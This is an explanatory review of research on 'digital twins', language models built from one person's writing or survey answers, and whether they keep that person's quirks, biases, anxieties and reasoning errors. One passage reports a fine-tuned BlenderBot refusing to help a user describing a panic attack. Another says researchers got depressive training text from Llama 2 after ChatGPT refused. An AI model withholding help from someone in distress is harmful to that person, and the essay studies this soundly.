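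Judges mostly recognized the prompted models by their excessive enthusiasm. Claude readily copied abbreviations and emoji, but one judge complained that the person would never have been so excited. If the source person is bitter or withdrawn, the model's cheerfulness hides the flaw being studied.

Fine-tuning caused a different problem. The models sometimes changed the subject or reversed an opinion in the middle of a conversation. Shi and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from their training data, because people in real chats respond to things outside the text. Two friends watching the same match, for example, will break off an argument to shout about a goal, but the transcript shows only the sudden change of subject.

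That fault comes from the personal corpus, but it isn't inherited in the sense used here. Tomas, the calm novelist, also watches football with his friends, and his chat logs would teach a model the same fault. The fault also makes bias harder to find, since a twin that changes its mind within three minutes may not lean consistently in any direction.

Judges didn't always mind the incoherence. One fine-tuned model, asked which class it used to skip, said that the number of classes it had skipped was insane, then that it hadn't skipped any, and concluded that the answer was "none". The judge found the reply authentic and gave it the top rating of 7. Another model claimed to have owned a 4K camera and to have given up photography. The judge couldn't remember the person ever being interested in photography, but still guessed human, with a rating of 6. People expect their friends to be a bit muddled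 over text, so incoherent replies can make a model seem more human even if the person it imitates was never muddled in that way.

How often the judge and the source person texted each other significantly predicted whether the judge guessed correctly, but how close they were did not. Good friends and even siblings struggled if they rarely exchanged messages. Recognising someone by text therefore mainly tests familiarity with how they text, which a sister may lack even if she knows all about her brother's temper and money troubles.

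Failing such a test can be just as uninformative. Judges reliably caught the models by asking about the recent Super Bowl halftime show or the weather where the person was. A perfect copy of someone's character would fail those questions too, unless it had access to the news.

### What friends look for

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, asked people directly how they tell someone they know from an impersonator. Their Personal Imitation Game uses the three-player structure of Alan Turing's original test. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players under aliases: a target, whom the interrogator knows, and an impersonator. The three discuss a set task, such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. The interrogator may not ask questions that would immediately identify the target, such as "What did I give you for your birthday?"

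The researchers first ran the game with 30 people in groups of three who knew each other well. Interrogators found the target in 17 of 30 rounds, about what chance would produce. In interviews afterwards, most groups said they had relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emoji, and signs of how diligent and outgoing the person was. They rarely mentioned values, preferences or neuroticism, the personality trait that covers anxiety, anger and low mood.

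A twin could therefore probably do well at this game without its source person's emotional flaws, and perhaps without their prejudices too. But ten minutes of planning an elephant rescue gives an anxious person little to worry about, and the same friends might have thought of neuroticism immediately if the topic had been an unanswered message. The count also relies on what players said in group interviews, which four researchers coded together rather than independently.

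The human rounds give a stronger reason for doubt. In 13 of the 30, a friend passed as the target by copying some of their spelling and sense of humour for ten minutes, without taking on their fears or blind spots. If a person can win by acting, a model's win can't show that the model picked up anything deeper than style.

In the second study, the researchers built a twin of the lead author using retrieval and prompting but no fine-tuning. The archive held 434,085 messages from six platforms, 39 percent of them sent by him. For each reply, a program found the 50 most relevant stretches of old conversation and put them in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with a 2,400-word autobiography, a description of his writing habits and his personality test scores. Twenty of his friends played without knowing that an AI was involved.

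In ten rounds, the twin played the target's role against a human friend who was trying to imitate the author, and the interrogators picked the twin in 7. In another twenty, the twin played against the author himself, and the interrogators picked the author in 13. Neither result differs reliably from chance (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26). Reaching the usual significance threshold would have taken nine wins in ten rounds or fifteen in twenty. The conditions weren't equal either, because by the later rounds all the friends had already read the twin's messages in an earlier game, and the author was typing in two chats at once.

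The players' comments are more useful than the scores. Several noticed that the twin had the author's habits but overdid them. It opened with "Yo bruh" three times in the same format, used too many emoji, and said "let's gooooo" early in the chat, though he tends to save it for the end. One friend called the twin incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't react, because the author "would've pushed back". To another, the twin seemed to lack his usual initiative.

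Wellyanto and colleagues note that their prompt may be part of the cause, since it told the model to stay on topic, which discourages arguments. The prompt also told the model not to repeat messages, but this had little effect. They found the personality scores the least useful part of the prompt and thought the scores mostly offset the model's default politeness. The scores covered traits such as anxiety, anger and depression, but the game couldn't test whether the twin expressed them at the right level.

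A tester could misjudge the author's flaws by not knowing his style or by seeing a twin built from only some of his messages. The author writes "ok2", which is Indonesian slang, and the model treated it as a typo until the description of his style explained it. An outsider checking the twin for inherited errors could make the same mistake. An early version that drew only on his WhatsApp messages, mostly with family, was polite and reserved, while one that drew only on Tinder was aggressively flirty, so testing each for flaws would have given a different impression of him. He had also removed sensitive conversations from the archive by hand to protect other people's secrets, but people tend to be at their worst in those conversations.

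### Losing the starting model's habits

Fine-tuning can remove a good deal of the starting model, at least from the phrasing, although the surface view holds that the model remains underneath the borrowed voice. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the books of one living author, including Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami. The models and writers from leading creative writing programmes then wrote passages of up to 450 words in each author's style. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing which came from a model. When judging style, they also saw a passage by the real author.

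When the models had only a prompt with 20 sample excerpts, expert readers clearly preferred the human imitations. After fine-tuning, the experts had an estimated 74 percent chance of choosing the model's passage as closer to the author's style, and general readers an 80 percent chance. A program that detects AI writing flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose prompted passages that the detector flagged, and clichés accounted for about 16 percent of that link. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for a share indistinguishable from zero.

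In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Paramveer Dhillon suggests that a prompted model has only a few pages from which to infer a voice, so it fills the gaps with generic literary habits, such as stock metaphors and over-explained emotions. In Dhillon's account, a model trained on all of an author's books relies less on these because it has learned the author's own habits.

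This experiment is good evidence about style but almost none about judgement. Every training example paired a passage with a detailed description of what happens in it, and at test time the model received another such description, so it never had to decide what Atwood would find worth writing about or what she would think of her characters.

The study can't show whether errors carry over either. Fine-tuning sometimes produced ungrammatical or inconsistent sentences, so Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o correct each passage first to keep these from swaying the readers. Its instructions covered spelling, grammar and "any other awkward construction/ logical inconsistency". That was reasonable for a study of literary quality, but it would also have removed any mistakes the model had picked up from the author. The model would have picked up few anyway, because copy-editors had already gone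 through the books.

Dhillon names Tony Tulathimutte as a writer whose style the fine-tuned model still struggled to match, and offers two explanations. Tulathimutte has published only two books, which leaves little to train on, and his transgressive humour and abrupt changes of tone are hard to imitate "without becoming generic or sanitized". The study found almost no relation between the amount of training text and how well its 30 models did, which is evidence against the first explanation. If the second is right, fine-tuning weakened the most abrasive voice while copying gentler ones well, as one would expect if extremes shrink towards the model's default. But this is only one writer, and a model trained less heavily to be polite might have done better.

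### Habits that cleaning removes, and errors that nobody tested

Of all the kinds of flaw, quirks have the best evidence behind them. Friends recognise the spelling, brevity and slang of fine-tuned models, and prefer them to prompted ones. Whether the models reproduce a quirk at the person's own rate is another matter. The training formula says they should, but a judge's guess or ranking can't confirm it. (The twin that overdid "Yo bruh" was only prompted, so it doesn't settle the point.)

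Routine data cleaning and generation settings may also make a twin's quirks rarer than the person's. Guo and colleagues removed repetitive replies and bare acknowledgements from the archive before training, and they penalised the model for reusing words when it generated answers. Shi and colleagues also filtered out repetitive phrases. These steps make a better chatbot, but they would also remove a habit like answering half of all messages with "haha ok", which may be the most recognisable thing about a person. Researchers could measure inherited quirks by counting them in the raw messages and again in the twin's output, with the penalty switched off.

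None of these experiments gave the model a problem that its source person was known to get wrong, so they don't show whether fine-tuning copies errors in reasoning. Suppose someone regularly puts more money into failing projects because they have already spent so much on them. A tester could give that person and their twin the same set of new investment decisions, and do the same with a more level-headed person and their twin. The test wouldn't need friends as judges. Friends might even make the results less reliable, because people often share their friends' prejudices and mistakes, and are then likely to take an error for common sense. Questionnaires that compare a twin's answers with the person's own can detect some of these shared errors.

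More rounds of the existing games would be of limited help. If friends can truly tell the author from his twin 65 percent of the time, it would take about 85 rounds, rather than 20, to have a good chance of detecting that ability. But all 85 would still be about one man, with no matched person's twin for comparison. Shi and colleagues had 12 people to compare, but they measured how convincing each twin was and did not measure the flaws of the person it was based on.

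## Are a person's unusual traits and biases kept or averaged away?

Researchers can give a person and their twin the same questionnaire and measure how much their answers differ on a single trait or opinion. Two studies that did this with prompted twins found averaging, meaning that the twins' answers drifted towards those of a typical person or of the starting model. A third study found much less averaging. The scores researchers usually report can make averaging hard to see.

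### How a good score can hide a poor likeness

Suppose three people fill in a neuroticism questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, with a population average of 2.7. Tomas scores 1.5, Ruth scores 2.7 and Ines scores 4.5. One builder makes twins whose scores are only half as far from the average as the person's own. Another makes twins that always score 2.7, regardless of the person.

| Person | Own score | Twin that keeps half the distance | Error | Twin that always scores 2.7 | Error |
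|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Ruth | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Ines | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Mean error | | | 0.5 | | 1.0 |

Researchers often turn the mean error into an accuracy score by dividing it by the length of the scale (here 4 points) and subtracting the result from 1. The first builder's twins score 0.875, which is less impressive than it seems because the second builder's twins score 0.75 without using any information about anyone. Both builders' twins are least accurate for Ines, the most troubled of the three, and make her look calmer than she is. This doesn't show in the mean, which combines her error with Ruth's error of zero.

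Correlation measures whether people with higher scores have twins with higher scores. For the first builder's twins it is a perfect 1, because halving every distance from the average leaves the order and the relative gaps intact. As long as a twin shrinks everyone alike, correlation can't detect the shrinkage, however severe it is. (The second builder's twins don't vary at all, so they have no correlation to compute, and researchers may simply record it as 0.)

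The problem does show up in the spread of the scores, because the standard deviation of the first builder's twins is half that of the people. But if a third builder swapped Ines's and Tomas's scores, the spread would be exactly right even though both twins would be very inaccurate. It therefore helps to have all three measures, and to see the errors separately for people at each end of the scale.

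Some shrinkage toward the average is also sensible forecasting. If the evidence about Ines is weak, a guess near the average will usually be more accurate than an extreme one. When the evidence correlates at only 0.2 with the truth, the guesses with the smallest expected squared error have a standard deviation a fifth as large as that of the people's true values. Averaging can therefore come from weak evidence about the person, or from a starting model that gives good evidence too little weight. More data should help with the first problem but may not help with the second.

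### Five hundred answers against fourteen facts

Peng and colleagues built each prompted twin from more than 500 of one person's survey answers, including responses to 279 personality items and tests of numeracy and reasoning. They then invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 people and their twins took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

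| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with the full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Using 500 answers instead of 14 demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance. The correlation did rise, but only to 0.197, about as strong as the link between height and intelligence. An earlier study of twins built from interviews reported a much higher figure, but it computed the correlation across questions for each person. That correlation can be high when most people answer the questions in a similar pattern, because a twin of anybody would follow it.

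Correlation can improve much more than accuracy. For one outcome, how much people felt they lacked control, adding the full answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. To explain this, Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins based on the full answers might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but the second pair correctly shows which person feels more helpless.

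The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Nearly all the twins answered that their father had only finished high school. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the people they were based on, 0.175 from those of GPT-4.1 with no personal information, and only 0.132 from those of twins given just the demographic facts. Peng and colleagues call the lack of variation insufficient individuation and the reliance on demographics stereotyping, the first two of the five distortions they describe.

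The third distortion Peng and colleagues describe is representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suspect that such people are better represented in the starting model's training text. Shrinkage could also explain part of the political difference, because pulling answers toward the average creates larger errors for people with strong views.

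The fourth is ideological bias. The twins were more likely than their source people to answer that most people can be trusted. They were also less critical of political donors who give to both parties, found targeted advertising less intrusive, and objected less to hiring algorithms. A suspicious person's twin would therefore tend to be less suspicious than that person. Limited evidence alone can't explain this, because it accounts for answers being too similar but not for the whole group shifting in one direction.

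The low correlation seems to be partly due to limited information about each person. Peng and colleagues gave the same personal information to XGBoost, a conventional prediction method, and trained it on other participants' real responses to each new question. Even when it was trained on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. GPT-4.1, which had seen none of those responses, did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people. Five hundred survey answers apparently reveal little about whether someone will share an article. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not significantly improve the results, although both models are now old.

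The correlations were lower for political questions and for questions where one answer looks more respectable. Peng and colleagues saw signs that twins tended to choose the respectable answer. That makes questionnaires a poor way to look for hidden prejudice. The biased manager will tick "yes" when asked whether he treats everyone equally, and a perfectly faithful twin would too.

### Facebook posts and the ends of the scale

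*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* used Facebook posts, which a builder is more likely to have than hundreds of survey answers. The posts came from 125 people, with roughly 870 words per person. These people had also taken a test of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The researchers put each person's posts in a model's prompt and had it answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire (12 items per trait) as that person. They tested GPT-4 and three small open models, both with and without the posts.

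Google's small Gemma model was off on neuroticism by an average of 0.65 points with the posts and 0.63 without them. The researchers got a larger error, 0.97, by drawing scores at random from population norms, but that baseline is easy to beat. Neuroticism scores in this group had a standard deviation of 0.75, so if they followed a bell curve, guessing the group's average every time would give an error of about 0.60. Gemma's results are what one would expect from a model that gives nearly everyone the same middling score.

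The researchers also split the errors by where people fell on each trait. GPT-4's average error on openness, which covers curiosity and receptiveness to new experiences, was 0.50, lower than the 0.68 from random draws. The error was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest openness, 0.4 for the middle half, and about 1.1 for the lowest quarter. Half of the group scored 4.25 or more out of 5, so a model that rates everyone as curious will usually be right. A conventional person who dislikes new things would get a twin that scores about a full point too high on openness.

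Averaging therefore doesn't always pull people towards the middle of the scale. If the starting model's default is near one end, a twin of someone at that end can be accurate without having learned anything about that person.

The posts did help in some cases. Llama's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68, and Mistral's error on extraversion fell from 1.32 to 0.88. Some of that improvement may have come from the instructions, because the prompt with posts told the model to be a digital twin of their writer, while the prompt without posts told it to answer about itself. A cleaner control would have given the model a different user's posts under the same instructions, just as testing Ines's twin requires Tomas's papers.

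In another test, the researchers gave each model the person's actual Big Five scores instead of the posts. GPT-4's answers then stayed close to the person's at both ends of the scale for extraversion and neuroticism, but the smaller models often drifted back towards typical answers. GPT-4 could evidently answer as a very neurotic person when told that the person was one, which counts somewhat against Branwen's view that post-training prevents chatbots from acting on a description. However, answering a questionnaire item about worrying is much easier than expressing worry consistently through a long conversation.

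*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* also found that longer text didn't reliably reduce the error. Similarly, in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, twins given only demographic facts answered a Big Five questionnaire with an average accuracy of 0.764. Adding the person's memories of the COVID-19 pandemic raised this to 0.765, while adding those memories, information about the pandemic and all the other psychological measures raised it to 0.796. Accuracy improved more when the input included direct information about a person's traits than when the models had to infer them.

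None of this shows what fine-tuning on years of someone's writing would do. Peng and colleagues mostly prompted their models and fine-tuned only one, on the whole panel's survey answers. The Facebook study used only prompting, its models are several generations old, and 870 words of public posts is a tiny sample compared with eight years of diaries.

### Where individual differences survived

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much better results from prompting alone. For each of 500 people, they gave three open models up to 766 of the person's answers from a long-running German household survey and had the models predict that person's answers to 183 other questions. Their best correlation was 0.590, three times the figure Peng and colleagues reported. On average, the spread of the predicted answers was 0.99 times the human spread for Qwen 3, 0.88 for Gemma 4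 and 1.07 for Ministral 3, so only Gemma's answers were clearly less varied than the human ones.

Personal information also helped most with answers that were hard to guess. Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted the questions by how well Qwen 3 did with no information about the person. Giving the model the full set of answers instead of basic demographics raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third of questions but by only 2.2 on the easiest third. One would expect the opposite if the model ignored whatever made a person unusual.

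But only about seven of the 183 questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. The largest groups were about migration and integration, housing, and work. Facts about these topics constrain one another in a way that opinions don't. For example, once a model knows that someone came to Germany as a refugee and rents a small flat, it can infer many other answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann think the most likely explanation is that their survey contains more individual information per question than the personality and cognitive items in the American one. Their result shows that prompted models can preserve individual differences when they have enough information to infer them, but it is only weak evidence that models would preserve someone's grudges or fears.

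The study also shows that twins' answers can vary as much as people's without closely matching the individuals the twins represent. When the models knew only basic demographics, the twins' answers already varied 0.98 times as much as the people's, but the correlations were only about 0.25 to 0.36.

A person's unusual traits can also be lost in how a builder records the evidence. One woman in the survey gave the lowest of six ratings to a statement about reacting with annoyance when others take her attention away. A summary written for the prompt recorded only that she does not react annoyed, which would also fit someone who gave a milder answer. When the prompt included all the available information, all three models were more accurate with raw answers than with summaries. Peng and colleagues lost almost nothing by summarising, but their summaries kept numerical scores and percentile ranks.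 A twin of Ines built from the sentence "she tends to worry" would start out milder than she is.

Some researchers compare twins' written answers with real people's, rather than their tick-box ones. Chen, Lalor and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaTwin*, prompted models with health-related data on more than 8,500 people. They asked each twin, among other questions, what made it most anxious about visiting the doctor. A program converted the twin's answer and the real person's answer into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then scored how similar the lists were. This method can check whether both answers mention needles or bad news, but it is less suited to measuring how anxious someone is, because a person who feels uneasy in the waiting room and a person who hasn't seen a doctor for ten years may write about the same things.

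### Textbook mistakes in place of the person's own

Hyper-rationality is the fifth distortion Peng and colleagues describe. They prompted the model to allow for human cognitive limits and biases, and included each person's answers to 16 earlier experiments on such biases. The twins still showed far more knowledge of fees and surcharges than the people they were modeled on, and they chose the sound answer more often on questions about using numbers in decisions.

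The twins also did not show the attraction effect, a bias that the human participants did show. In this effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the existing choices makes that choice more popular. For example, a shopper torn between a cheap camera and a good one is more likely to buy the good one if the shop also displays a slightly worse camera at the same price.

People showed a default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, when choosing a green energy plan but not when deciding about organ donation. Their twins showed it only for organ donation. Organ donation is the subject of a famous experiment on defaults, and Peng and colleagues think the twins' answers reflected material about it in the model's training data.

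The same researchers found something similar with false news. They asked 1,003 people how likely they were to share 16 headlines, half of them false. Some people first judged the accuracy of other headlines or answered a question about whether accuracy matters. Earlier research had found that these tasks make people share more selectively. In this study, the tasks had no reliable effect on the people, but their digital twins became more selective, as the earlier research would have predicted.

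In these cases the twins showed the mistakes and improvements that psychologists have reported in people generally, even where the people they were modeled on behaved differently. The comparisons are between group averages, so they don't show whether someone especially prone to accepting defaults had a twin with the same weakness. They do show that a tester could easily mistake a general human tendency for one copied from a particular person. A twin that puts more money into failing projects, for example, might do so only because the model has read that people do.

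### Whose prejudice is it?

The same problem arises with political groups. In the study of fees and surcharges, conservatives supported regulation less than liberals did, among both people and twins, but the twins exaggerated liberals' support. An invented example shows how well a twin can score when it knows only a person's politics.

| Person | Own support for regulation (1 to 7) | Twin's answer |
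|---|---|---|
| Committed liberal | 6 | 6 |
| Doubtful liberal | 4 | 6 |
| Doubtful conservative | 4 | 2 |
| Committed conservative | 2 | 2 |

In this example, the accuracy is 0.83 and the correlation is 0.71. All the liberals share one twin, and all the conservatives share another. The twins' answers still vary 1.4 times as much as the people's, so the overall spread would not reveal the averaging. The two doubters, one in each group, agree exactly, but their twins are four points apart. Averaging within a group can therefore make a moderate person's twin more extreme than the person. A tester would notice the averaging by comparing people within the same group, because their twins don't vary at all.

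*Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) describes models that draw on each member's tweets to write new ones that are largely indistinguishable from real ones. Much of what a politician writes follows the party line, which a model could reproduce knowing only the member's party. A better test of whether the model had captured a member's political lean would be to have it write about an issue on which that member disagrees with the party.

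If the biased manager's twin marks down provincial applicants, the bias may likewise come from his own assessments, from the starting model's idea of how such managers behave, or from a bias that the starting model shows no matter whom it imitates. A tester can run the model with no information about him, then with only his age, sex, job and region, and then with his writing. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 points in the first run, 1.2 in the second and 1.5 in the third. Most of the penalty then appears without his writing, so a fair-minded manager with the same background could also get a prejudiced twin, as the elderly farmer's tolerant neighbour could. A similar problem can affect the biased manager's anxious sister if a builder uses one of the templates in *PersonaTwin*, which can turn a high anxiety score into a passage about worrying over medical procedures. Her twin may then express the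 fears of a typical anxious patient, which may not be hers.

Fine-tuning can do better than this, at least when the training data contain the judgements themselves. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The raters judged how offensive, polite, intimate, safe or positive messages and conversations were. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a rater ID, or both.

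On new texts rated by the same people, the demographic facts improved the predictions somewhat. The identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to it made no substantial difference. When the researchers tested the model on people whose ratings it had never seen, demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

To find out why demographics had helped at all, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters who had a unique combination of the four facts with raters whose combination was common. Predictions improved mainly for the raters with unique combinations. The model had apparently used a description such as "a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree" to identify the one rater who fitted it, and had learned little about how such women rate messages in general. The identification numbers also brought the predicted mix of ratings closer to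 the real one on texts where people disagreed.

Habitually taking offence at remarks that most people let pass is a systematic bias, so this is evidence that fine-tuning can pick up an individual's bias without relying on a stereotype. But all the raters shared one model, which predicted ratings and did not generate text, and its predictions were still far from perfect. It also learned from explicit ratings, whereas a model trained on someone's emails would have to infer the same bias from passing remarks.

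Training on more data doesn't guarantee that a model learns about individuals. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments, and that these models matched the overall pattern of human answers better than GPT-4o did. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) notes that the main evaluation compared distributions of responses. A model can correctly predict that 30 percent of a crowd will object to something without being able to predict which people will object.

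The choice of starting model may matter as well. Orlikowski and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 that had not gone through post-training, while Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which had. Binz and colleagues, cited by Kinzinger and Hartmann, found that post-training makes models behave less like people across several model families. The two fine-tuning experiments differ in too many other ways for the starting model to explain their results. Still, the biased manager's flaw would probably be most likely to survive if a builder took a model that had not been post-trained and fine-tuned it on the manager's past decisions, each paired with the application he was judging.

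## Do depression, anxiety and cognitive decline carry over?

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on the writing of one distressed person and then measured whether the model showed the same distress. The averaging in questionnaire studies suggests a prompted twin of an anxious person would usually be calmer than the person. Experiments that fine-tune models on gloomy sentences or choices suggest a distressed outlook is easy to teach. But another language model wrote the training data in those experiments, so there was no source person.

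### Depressed personas without depressed people

The chatbots in the 2025 eRisk research contest appear to have got their symptoms of depression from prompts rather than from fine-tuning on real people's writing. Contestants interviewed twelve chatbots and estimated how depressed each one was. *DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (Miyaguchi, Guecha and colleagues, 2025), by one of the competing teams, says the organisers fine-tuned the chatbots on real users' writings. But *TalkDep* (Wang, Perez and colleagues, 2025), by the team that built the chatbots, says they used prompts and no real patient data. The team worked with clinical psychologists to write each persona a life story, a way of speaking, up to four main symptoms and a preset score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 63. They put all this in a model's prompt, along with invented therapy conversations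 as examples. Maria, the most depressed of the twelve, was assigned a score of 40.

The organisers did fine-tune models for the 2026 contest. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) describes twenty personas, each a LoRA add-on to the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CLEF, the conference that hosts the contest, describes them as "fine-tuned with diverse user histories", and eRisk calls one of them a "simulated patient persona" in its notes. Neither description shows that each persona was trained on one person's posts.

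The personas were also hard to assess. One denied being hard on itself in one session but agreed in another that it was "definitely harder on myself". Another had a target score of 6, which counts as minimal depression, but the two versions of Gong and Guecha's interviewing program scored it at 28 and about 20. Gong and Guecha attribute such overestimates to personas deflecting questions. That explanation fits poorly because evasive answers should hide symptoms. The program may have counted ordinary complaints as symptoms, or the fine-tuned persona may have been gloomier than its designers intended.

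*Developing Virtual Personas from User-Level Social Media Data* (2026) comes closest to a study of real distressed people. The researchers took the posting histories of Italian Reddit users who reported depression or anxiety, anonymised them by hand and condensed them into prompts. Two models then answered short depression and anxiety questionnaires (the PHQ-9 and GAD-7) as each user. In the best condition, the depression totals correlated at 0.98 with a psychologist's ratings. Agreement was weaker for anxiety.

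The study used prompting rather than fine-tuning. It also used a psychologist's judgement as the standard rather than the users' own answers, so the result mainly shows that a model can draw the same conclusions about someone as a professional does. As with the personality scores, the correlation could be this high even if every twin had much milder symptoms than the person it was based on.

### Training on depressive sentences

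Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment and Manipulation of Latent Constructs in Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested whether depressive text could change a model's scores. They worked mostly with BERT and its relatives, older models that are much smaller than modern chatbots. These models can't hold a conversation, so the team turned questionnaire items into pairs of sentences and measured how strongly a model rated the second as following from the first. One pair was "People whom I counted on fail me" and "It always happens to me". A pessimistic model should give this pair a higher score than an optimistic one would.

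ChatGPT refused to write depressive text, so the researchers had Llama 2 write 200 sentences in a depressed mood on various topics, then trained seven models on them. The average depression score rose from −0.37 to 0.30 and the anxiety score from 0.06 to 0.37, on a standardised scale where one unit is roughly the standard deviation across 88 models. Training on sentences that presented life as understandable, manageable and meaningful lowered both scores.

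To check whether any unpleasant text would have had the same effect, Reuben and colleagues trained the models on 1,003 negative sentences from a collection of hate speech and offensive language, and found no significant change. But the depression score still rose by 0.37, more than half of the 0.67 rise after the depressive sentences. With seven models, a real effect of that size could easily miss significance, so the control does little to rule out that explanation.

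The researchers also trained a small conversational model, BlenderBot, on the depressive sentences. They told it before and after the training that they thought they were having a panic attack. Before the training, it expressed sympathy, offered to try to help and asked what was going on. Afterwards, it consistently expressed sympathy and added, "I can't help you, but I wish I could." The researchers call this result anecdotal, but it is a useful example of what to look for. The model refused to help someone who had asked for it, and a search for depressive vocabulary would have missed this because the reply contains no especially gloomy word.

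### Training on nothing but choices

A model fine-tuned on depressive sentences learns depressive vocabulary along with whatever else it learns from them. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, kept that vocabulary out of what the model had to produce. They used an open model, gpt-oss-20B, to write 1,000 everyday scenarios for depression and another 1,000 for paranoia. For each scenario, their program picked a symptom from the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, and one of twenty areas of life, such as work or money.

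Each scenario had four possible responses, two healthy and two maladaptive. One depressed response to a party invitation was to stay away to avoid bringing everyone down. When a neighbour looked at the house, a paranoid response was to conclude that the neighbour was watching and to close the blinds.

The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune two open chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained each model to read the scenario and the four responses and output the number (1 to 4) of a maladaptive one. The loss was computed only on that digit. For comparison, they trained other copies to pick the healthy responses.

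None of this training asked the models to write about feelings, but it changed how they continued sentence openings that Milano and Marocco took from a psychological sentence-completion test. After "I feel", the model trained on healthy choices gave "grateful" a probability of 0.40. The most likely words from the model trained on depressed choices were "tired" (0.08), "sad" (0.05) and "nothing" (0.04). These add up to only 0.17, so this model's probability was also spread much more widely across possible words.

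To measure the whole change and not just the top few words, the researchers compared the two models' next-word probabilities, P and Q. One of their measures was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The sums run over the possible next words. The result is 0 if the two models assign identical probabilities and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 if they never give probability to the same word. For the depressed version of Qwen, it averaged 0.23 on the psychological openings and 0.10 on unrelated factual ones such as "The capital of France is". For Llama, the averages were 0.19 and 0.13. Each average covers ten openings. Both models changed more on the psychological openings, but Llama also changed considerably on the factual ones.

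A divergence also doesn't show whether a model became gloomier or changed in some other way. When the researchers trained Qwen to choose at random, its divergence on the psychological openings still reached 0.15. The questionnaires separate the versions better. The table gives the average probability that each version of Qwen assigned to the severe or suspicious answers.

| What Qwen learned to choose | Depression scale | Paranoia scale |
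|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed responses | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid responses | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random responses | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Negative responses not tied to a disorder | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The depressed and paranoid versions scored high on different scales. They should have looked alike if the training had only taught the model to favour certain digits, or had damaged it. But in the last row, Qwen scored nearly as high on depression after learning to pick generally negative responses (0.82 against 0.88, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals). The depressed version's low paranoia score sets it apart, so a tester who gave a twin only a depression scale couldn't tell a depressed character from a generally negative one.

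### Why the digits matter

Training changed a pattern of choices, and the model's language changed with it. The surface view, that fine-tuning mainly copies a voice, doesn't easily explain this, because there was no voice to copy. The selection view fits well, since a character who keeps turning down parties out of self-blame is also likely to say "I feel tired". Milano and Marocco offer a similar explanation, that depressed language is the most efficient way for a model to predict a depressed agent's actions, though they didn't look inside the models to check.

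The depressed version also scored about 0.80 on anxiety, although the researchers hadn't included anxiety among the symptoms for the depression scenarios. The two often occur together in people, but a twin is supposed to resemble one person, and someone who was depressed without being especially anxious could get an anxious twin this way. The paranoid version produced even more invented detail. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, it described a boss who was giving it the silent treatment and friends who were spreading rumours. A bereaved family might well mistake such details from a griefbot for something the dead person had kept from them.

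The finding suggests that builders may not remove the distress by removing distressed wording. If they deleted every "everything is ruined" from the papers of Ines, the invented novelist who catastrophises, but left in her decisions to cancel trips and avoid her editor, a model trained on the rest might still write gloomily.

The experiment only partly supports that, because the choices included emotional language. The model didn't have to write that it would bring everyone down, but it read that sentence and learned to select it. A calendar full of cancelled dinners gives much less information about why they were cancelled, and nobody has tried training on one.

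The paper also says the model was "explicitly instructed to select the maladaptive option" during training. If the prompts contained that instruction, the spread into free text is more surprising, since Marks and colleagues note that training a model on insecure code doesn't make it broadly harmful when the prompts openly ask for such code.

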